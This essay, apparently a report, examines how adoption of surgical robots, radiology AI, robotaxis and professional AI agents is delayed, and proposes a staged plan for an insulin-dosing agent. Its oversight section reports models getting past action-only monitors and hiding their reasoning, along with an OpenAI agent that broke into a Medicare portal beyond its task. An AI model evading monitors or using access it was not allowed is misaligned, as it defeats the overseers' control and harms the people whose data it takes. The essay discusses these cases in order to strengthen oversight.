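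In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Narayanan doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The critics' replies

Critics answer that AI, unlike electricity, might help run trials and train surgeons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect any benefit. Treatments that clearly work can get through trials faster.

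This argument applies to surgical robots too. The trial of 9,400 patients per group was for a robot that halved the surgeon's injury rate. If the robot's rate were 0.05%, about 2,100 per group would be enough. Better capability would therefore shorten the evidence stage as well as development. But ROBODOC's maker would still have had to wait years to learn whether the implants lasted longer, however well the robot had cut.

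*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. The blogger expects developers to reach that point by paying people to record their work and training on the recordings, much as SRT-H's developers did for gallbladder removal. If that succeeded, companies would have fewer workers to retrain, but patients and regulators would still have to decide whether to let the machine operate.

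Companies and the public may also bypass the gatekeepers. Someone with gallstones can ask a chatbot for advice without permission from a doctor or an insurer, and a new company can build its business around AI instead of persuading an old one to change. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster. They cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, but this use made up only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

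Malicious users can avoid the institutional delays. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for an organization to adopt it. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but considers its risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, also accepts much of what they say about slow adoption but objects that they use it to play down AI's impact.

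The critics are right that some stages can shrink or disappear. How much this matters depends on who has to agree before someone can use the technology, which is very different for radiology and taxis.

### Radiology

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026) reported in October that Nevada had only nine radiologists per 100,000 residents. Clinics there were using AI for administrative work, while doctors still made the final decision on diagnoses.

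*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than a shortage of radiologists would be, because technologists operate the scanners and the forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images.

A shortage of radiologists doesn't show that AI reads scans badly, because hospitals could use AI widely and still need as many radiologists as before if demand for scans grew. If better software let radiologists do 1.56 times as much work, as in the earlier example, and demand grew by an assumed 5% a year, the growth would offset the whole gain in about nine years.

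Curtis Langlotz, director of Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting abnormalities and flagging urgent cases can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which findings are false. If checking made reading take 25% longer, s would be 0.8 and the radiologist in the example would get through about 9% less work. Fear of lawsuits could slow radiologists further, given how mock jurors in the Bernstein group's experiment treated a radiologist who had missed something the AI found.

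The data company MedScout concluded in November that reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools become widely used, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). MedScout also found that the shortage was leading hospitals to buy AI to handle more scans, not to replace the people who read them.

Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better software doesn't quickly replace a profession. But radiology is a poor test of what would happen if AI could do the whole job, because hospitals have mostly bought tools for parts of that job. Hinton's forecast was about reading scans, but his advice about training assumed that a machine that could read them would replace radiologists.

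### Driverless taxis

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, but Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. In 2025 its cars provided 15 million rides, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By October 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities. That month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

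Developers of surgical robots can expand their tests only as fast as is safe, a limit that also slowed self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that developers improved the cars by driving them on real roads and using the data to improve the next version. Because each expansion had to be safe, this cycle took more than two decades. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could repeat a similar cycle millions of times within hours because losing a game hurt nobody. Regulation doesn't explain most of the early delay in self-driving cars, since Arizona's governor welcomed tests in 2015, five years before the Phoenix service opened to everyone.

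Once the cars were reliable enough, several later stages were short.

| Stage | AI that reads scans | Driverless taxis | Autonomous soft-tissue surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Developers can test on old scans first | Test cars can drive with a human ready to take over | Developers need animals, then patients |
| Payment | Hospitals and insurers decide | Passengers pay a fare | Insurers pay for the operation, not the robot's work |
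| Training | Radiologists must learn when to trust it | Passengers need almost none | Surgeons must learn to supervise |
| Reorganization | Hospitals fit it into existing work | Waymo built its own service | Hospitals would have to change their operating rooms |

Waymo ran its cars itself and sold rides to the public, so it didn't have to persuade taxi drivers to supervise their replacements. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to bypass existing institutions in this way. Laser eye surgery spread similarly, through clinics that patients paid directly.

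Regulators and safety still affect how quickly robotaxis are adopted. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyzed state data showing that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and ridership was weak in July and August. It also needed the state's approval, granted in August, to expand to Sacramento and San Diego.

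Waymo's ride service is still small and expensive. Fifteen million rides a year is about one for every 23 Americans. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. In California, nearly half the miles Waymo drove that quarter carried no passenger. Its cars also stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides. Remote help works partly because a car can usually stop and wait, which a surgical robot can't do when it has just torn an artery.

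Safety slowed the development of self-driving taxis for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but riders adopted them quickly once a company with enough money could sell a reliable service directly. An autonomous surgical robot could spread as quickly only if its maker could also avoid most of the later stages of adoption, but patients can't order operations directly from it.

### What delay costs and what it prevents

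*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites an estimate that people worldwide need about 143.1 million more operations each year than they receive. That is about 45 times the number surgeons performed with da Vinci in 2025. If autonomous robots could eventually supply 1% of the missing operations, each year of delay would mean about 1.4 million fewer operations.

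The millions of missed operations are a reason to take delays to surgical robots seriously, but they don't show that the FDA or cautious surgeons are responsible, since many places without surgeons are short of other staff too. Delay more plausibly does harm indirectly. Companies develop robots mainly for rich countries, so a long delay there also postpones the cheaper versions that poorer countries might be able to buy.

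Releasing an immature technology can also cause harm. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Surgical software could have similar hidden faults, especially since models in the field have typically been trained on only dozens of cases, as *Evolving surgical teams* notes.

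Early use of a surgical robot can harm patients. Hospitals adopted ROBODOC without knowing whether it caused more hip dislocations. If dislocations had increased as much across all 10,000 German operations as they did in Honl's trial, about 1,400 more patients would have dislocated a hip. The true number was probably lower, because another German series found no such increase.

Whether a surgical robot is a good choice for a patient depends on the alternatives. Suppose a robot severed the bile duct in 2% of gallbladder removals. The rate in ordinary operations is 0.5%, so using the robot on 100,000 patients who could have had an ordinary operation would cause 1,500 extra injuries. A patient with a dangerous gallbladder infection and no surgeon within reach might still be better off with the robot. But repairing a severed bile duct takes a skilled surgeon, so the places where patients would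 have most reason to accept the risk are also the least able to treat the injury.

Delay protects patients only if someone learns something from it. ROBODOC's American trial paused for a year for lack of insurance, which produced no new evidence about the robot, and neither does waiting for a billing decision. A trial does protect later patients, and simulation can't yet replace it, since some of the retractor policies from Wang's group performed badly outside the simulator.

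The easiest time to save is therefore between the stages. The FDA and Medicare already review some devices in parallel, as they did with a stool test for colon cancer in 2014. If insurers worked out payment during the trials, the hypothetical robot would become routine in 17 years instead of 20. That would save as much time as developing it twice as fast, with no fewer patients in the trials.

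## What the surgical record implies for AI agents in professional work

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI agent from the company Doctronic. Unlike a surgical robot, the agent doesn't have to see through blood or judge how hard to pull on an artery, so it avoids the difficulty of working with soft tissue. But rare mistakes, regulators, lawsuits and wary professionals could still limit its use, as they could for agents that do legal research, trade securities or design structures.

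### Utah's prescription agent

The agent renews only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It verifies the patient's identity and checks for reasons the drug might now be unsafe. It then approves the renewal or, if uncertain, passes the case to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The pilot excludes high-risk medications. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors review the agent's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

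The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals. State and federal laws don't technically allow this. But Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

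The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after patients could already use the system. In April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient and adjust the dose safely. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the request. Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that the state had kept the pilot running. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and students, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

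Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the first five months of cases. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Some of those disagreements might be harmless differences of judgment, but a doctor's agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was safe, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

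Even if none of the first 250 patients had a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

### Long tasks and rare mistakes

The evaluation group METR tracks AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the pace held, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, so decades of slow progress in surgical robotics are a poor guide to how soon agents will be capable.

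A 50% success rate is useful in programming, where people can run the code and try again. A pharmacist or a structural engineer needs something much closer to 100%. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The longest task it can finish with reliability r is then

t = H × log(r) / log(0.5)

where H is its time horizon. With H at 27 hours, t is 8.7 hours for 80% reliability, 23 minutes for 99% and a little over two minutes for 99.9%. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, and some notice and repair their mistakes, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the usable length shrinks.

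METR warns against treating its time horizons as a measure of all intellectual work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its human completion times are for people new to the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models do in real jobs. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some real assignments may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than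 they are. But the gap resembles the one between a surgical robot's results on a bench and its results in a patient, and is a reason to test agents on the work they will do.

Missing information can also cause mistakes, as a smoky camera image does in surgery. The Doctronic agent can't examine the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the agent should at least be required to have access to the health record from the patient's in-person provider, and compared this with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also decide with little information.

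In 2012, a software failure cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Its staff had updated seven of eight servers and left old code on the last. Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending millions of unintended orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the losses worse.

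### Who has to approve an agent

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot, but it can usually sell an agent that drafts contracts without anyone's permission. Most American rules for professional work apply to the person or firm responsible for the work and leave the choice of tools to them.

| | Who answers for the work | Does anyone have to authorize the software first? | When a mistake may come to light |
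|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A licensed clinician | Often, if it directs treatment | Within hours, or after months |
| Law | The lawyer who signs or advises | No | When a judge checks a filing, or years later in a dispute |
| Finance | The firm and its supervisors | Usually not, though brokers must set automatic limits on trading | Within seconds, or in a crisis |
| Engineering | A licensed engineer who seals the plans | Usually not, with exceptions such as aircraft software | During review, or under an unusual load |

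Courts penalize lawyers for careless use of AI after the mistake has been made. In Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for filing a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI if they understand its limits, protect clients' information and check its output as closely as the task requires. This advice does not require lawyers to use agents that have been tested.

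Companies that sell directly to the public face little more scrutiny before they start selling. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" and sold subscriptions before the US Federal Trade Commission took action against it in 2024. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Medicine has stricter controls. In 2016, Congress exempted from device regulation some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for the advice. An agent that changes a treatment by itself doesn't qualify for that exemption. But Utah's pilot shows that a state office and a federal agency can allow an agent to be used without the kind of trial that ROBODOC's maker had to run.

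### Liability and professional interest

Organizations that use agents can expect to be held responsible for what the agents do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The national federation of US medical boards similarly advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI remains responsible for the patient's care. A doctor who signs off on an agent's work is therefore in much the same position as a surgeon supervising a robot.

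The da Vinci lawsuits showed that liability doesn't necessarily stop a product from spreading. It could have even less effect on AI agents whose mistakes cost each client a few hundred dollars, because few people would sue over that amount. It should matter most for agents whose mistakes can injure people or ruin a business.

Professionals also have more to gain from agents than surgeons had from autonomous robots. A surgeon would have had to stand beside the robot, while a lawyer can assign research to an agent and do something else. Whether the lawyer profits depends on how the client pays. If an agent cuts a ten-hour task to two hours, a lawyer with a flat fee keeps the whole gain. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour earns $600 instead of $3,000, because the bar association's advice allows billing only for time spent. Unless that lawyer finds more clients, the firm pays for the tool and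 someone else keeps the saving, as happened to hospitals with Sedasys.

Doctors in Utah have mixed interests. Renewing prescriptions takes time they could spend on other patients, but a renewal can also be the reason for a paid visit. The medical board's safety concerns are reasonable whatever its members stand to gain or lose.

### Oversight that may be getting weaker

A surgeon watching a robot can lose concentration. So can people who supervise software agents, and an agent may also take thousands of actions, more than any person could follow. Developers therefore use other AI models as monitors. A monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both, and can block an action or alert a human.

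The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 2 that many of the properties this kind of oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

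OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue. It found that models with better initial training on text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that later stages of training can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

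Both sets of tests measured what models can do. They don't show how often an agent misleads its overseers in ordinary work. Still, the results are a reason to worry about any plan to give agents more freedom and watch them closely.

An incident in Australia shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed. On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails the government released in November.

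| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

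OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized and said the unauthorized access had happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have, so the case doesn't show what a customer's agent would have done. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Australia's prime minister called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

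Poor records also make it harder to decide who is to blame. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. A patient suing over a severed bile duct could at least ask for the robot's video. If an agent's written reasoning doesn't reflect why it acted, its log may do little to settle who was at fault.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Software is much easier to test than a robot. Showing that a robot injures fewer than one patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations without an injury, while an agent could work through 3,000 old prescription requests in an afternoon. But old records only show what happened after the doctor's decision, so if the agent would have chosen differently, nobody knows how the patient would have done.

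Agents are also cheap to copy. A hospital would have to buy a second robot to double its robotic surgery, but a clinic can start another copy of an agent within minutes. Every copy has the same faults, however. If a doctor with 100 patients misunderstands a new drug warning, at most 100 people are at risk. An agent that serves 100,000 patients could make the same mistake with every one who takes the drug. Its developer could correct all the copies at once, which is impossible with doctors, but that wouldn't undo harm already done. Updates can also introduce faults, as one did at Knight Capital.

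The biggest difference may be who decides to adopt the technology. A surgeon can't use an autonomous robot without the hospital's knowledge, but a doctor or accountant can open an AI system on a phone. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who said they used some form of AI in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Much of that use was for paperwork, and none of it required rebuilding an operating room. Employers may have to write rules for tools their employees already depend on.

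### Will agents stall or spread too fast?

Someone who expects agents to repeat the history of surgical robots can point to Utah, where doctors were still reviewing the agent's decisions after five months, even though the law had been waived and the FDA had not intervened. The medical profession was also asking for more control. Lawyers must still sign court filings, and engineers must seal plans. If professionals keep checking each step, agents will save less time than their abilities suggest, and the professions will look much the same in ten years.

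The opposite prediction is that agents will spread faster than evidence of their safety. Utah supports this prediction too, because the state put the agent to work before its own medical board knew about it. Elsewhere there is often no such board to consult. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) names critical national infrastructure and financial services among the high-stakes settings where agents may work, and in many cases an organization in either sector could decide on its own to deploy one. A new model can be in use at work within a day of its release, while a trial may need to follow patients for a year.

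These predictions are partly compatible, because a professional can approve every step without checking it properly. A doctor who approves 100 renewals an hour has 36 seconds for each. Official records would list every decision as the doctor's, although the agent had made nearly all of them. Surgery had no equivalent, because a da Vinci robot's instruments move only when the surgeon moves the controls.

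Agents will therefore probably spread fastest in work that nobody has to sign. Where someone must sign, agents may come to make more of the decisions in practice even if their formal autonomy stalls. Regulators could detect this by recording how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the agent's decision. If reviewers almost never intervene, the agent may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Planting mistakes in the agent's work and checking whether reviewers catch them can show which.

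### A test case: adjusting insulin doses

Utah's agent continues a dose that a doctor has chosen. An agent that changed doses would be more useful and more dangerous. Long-acting insulin for type 2 diabetes is a good example, because finding the right dose is tedious but the method is simple. Patients measure their blood sugar each morning. Under one schedule in the American Diabetes Association's guidelines, they add 2 units every three days until the reading reaches its target, and cut the dose by 10% to 20% after an unexplained low. Too much insulin can make a patient lose consciousness within hours, while too little damages the body over years.

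In a small trial that Nayak and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023, a voice assistant helped patients manage their insulin by applying instructions their doctors had written. The trial followed 32 adults for eight weeks, and half of them used the assistant. Those patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while at least half of the patients in ordinary care had not reached theirs by the end. Only 16 patients used the assistant, which is too few to show much about rare injuries.

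Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent that can also ask about meals and illness, interpret the answers, and change the dose without waiting for a nurse.

### Setting the task and measuring the result

The clinic should first narrowly define what the agent may do. It could adjust one type of insulin, for adults who aren't pregnant and have healthy kidneys, by at most 2 units every three days and never above a ceiling the doctor sets. Without these limits, an agent that misheard one number could raise a patient's dose from 30 units to 45 in one night, whereas with them a faulty agent would need eight increases over three weeks.

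Instructions alone do not reliably limit what an agent does. OpenAI's agent was assigned to research spending and broke into a portal while doing so. The clinic's software should therefore reject any change outside the permitted range, and the agent should have no access to other prescriptions.

The Utah board's complaint about refills also applies here, because a narrow task can leave out the reassessment that makes it safe. ROBODOC's task was narrow, and its patients still suffered muscle damage. A patient who is losing weight or vomiting may need much less insulin, or a different diagnosis. Narrow limits help only if the clinic also assigns someone to watch for problems outside them.

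The clinic should then judge the agent by how patients do over months, especially how many reach their target and how many have a severe low. It is easier to measure how often the agent agrees with doctors, as the Utah reviewers did for renewals, but both can choose the wrong dose, and when they differ, the agent's choice may be better.

Outcome trials would be more manageable here than in surgery, though developers will say they are slow and expensive. If 2% of patients normally have a severe low in a year, a trial with about 1,140 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 4%. Researchers have run larger trials of dosing software. Poller and colleagues (2008) compared computer-assisted dosing of blood thinners with dosing by experienced staff in more than 13,000 patients and found no significant overall difference in bleeding, clots and similar events.

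### Settling responsibility and testing takeover

Before the first patient starts, the developer and the clinic should agree in writing who pays for which kind of injury. The developer could take responsibility for doses the agent chooses within its limits, as the maker of IDx-DR did for that system's diagnoses. The clinic could take responsibility for enrolling unsuitable patients or ignoring alerts. An insurer would then have to price the agent's failures, which would give the developer a reason to measure them.

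Such an agreement wouldn't bind a patient or a court, and a powerful developer could use it to shift blame to a nurse. One protection is to assign each risk to whoever can prevent it. It would be unfair to blame a nurse for a mistake that appeared for ten seconds in a queue of hundreds.

If the agent has 1,000 patients and changes each dose every three days, a nurse has about 333 changes a day to approve. At a minute each, that takes about five and a half hours, so the clinic shouldn't claim that one nurse with other duties is checking them all. It can employ more nurses, have the agent change doses less often, or let it make small changes without approval.

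The clinic should test whether its nurses can take over. It could insert wrong doses into the queue, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the nurses catch and how fast. An insulin error leaves more time to respond than a torn artery does, but nurses can use that time only if they know there is a problem. OpenAI's staff had 54 days before they recorded the Medicare breach, and Knight's staff had the warning emails before the market opened.

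The test should include switching the agent off, because stopping it isn't always safe. A patient whose agent stops working will probably keep injecting the last dose, even when too ill to eat. Nurses need a list of those patients and enough staff to call them.

### Reporting failures and widening autonomy

If the agent gives a dangerous dose, the clinic should report it promptly to the developer and the regulator. Other clinics using the same version should be told within days, because their agents may be about to make the same mistake. Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, which is a long time for software that treats patients every night. Australia's experience also suggests agreeing in advance on a named recipient who will read the reports.

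Companies have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes, since reporting them can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation reduced this problem by making reporting less risky. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA program, and those who do so promptly can usually avoid a penalty. A similar program could protect clinics that report near misses, without excusing developers that ignore the reports.

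The agent's freedom should grow only as the evidence does.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose doses that nobody follows | No dangerous proposal among 3,000, as judged by doctors |
| Approval | Suggest changes that a nurse accepts or rejects | Nurses catch at least 90% of planted mistakes |
| Supervised | Make changes of up to 2 units, with a nurse on call | Severe lows no more common than in ordinary care during a year-long trial |
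| Wider | Make larger changes or adjust a second drug | A new trial of the new task |

Three hundred patients could yield 3,000 proposals in a month. But proposals for the same patient resemble each other, so 1,000 patients with three proposals each would be stronger evidence.

The hardest objection to this plan is that the evidence goes out of date. At the pace METR currently measures, the best models would handle tasks ten times as long by the end of the year-long trial as at the start, and the developer would want to replace the version that passed. The developer could keep the tested version unchanged for as long as it works well, since adjusting insulin doesn't require the newest model. It could also use a predetermined change control plan, the FDA's route for updates agreed in advance. The tests for each update would have to include the planted mistakes, because a new version may fail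 in ways that nurses haven't learned to recognize.

Waiting also harms patients whose blood sugar stays too high. The clinic can reduce that harm by starting with the patients whose doses nobody is adjusting, since they have the most to gain. These patients may also have the least contact with a nurse, so the clinic would have to pay for that contact before letting the agent change a dose.
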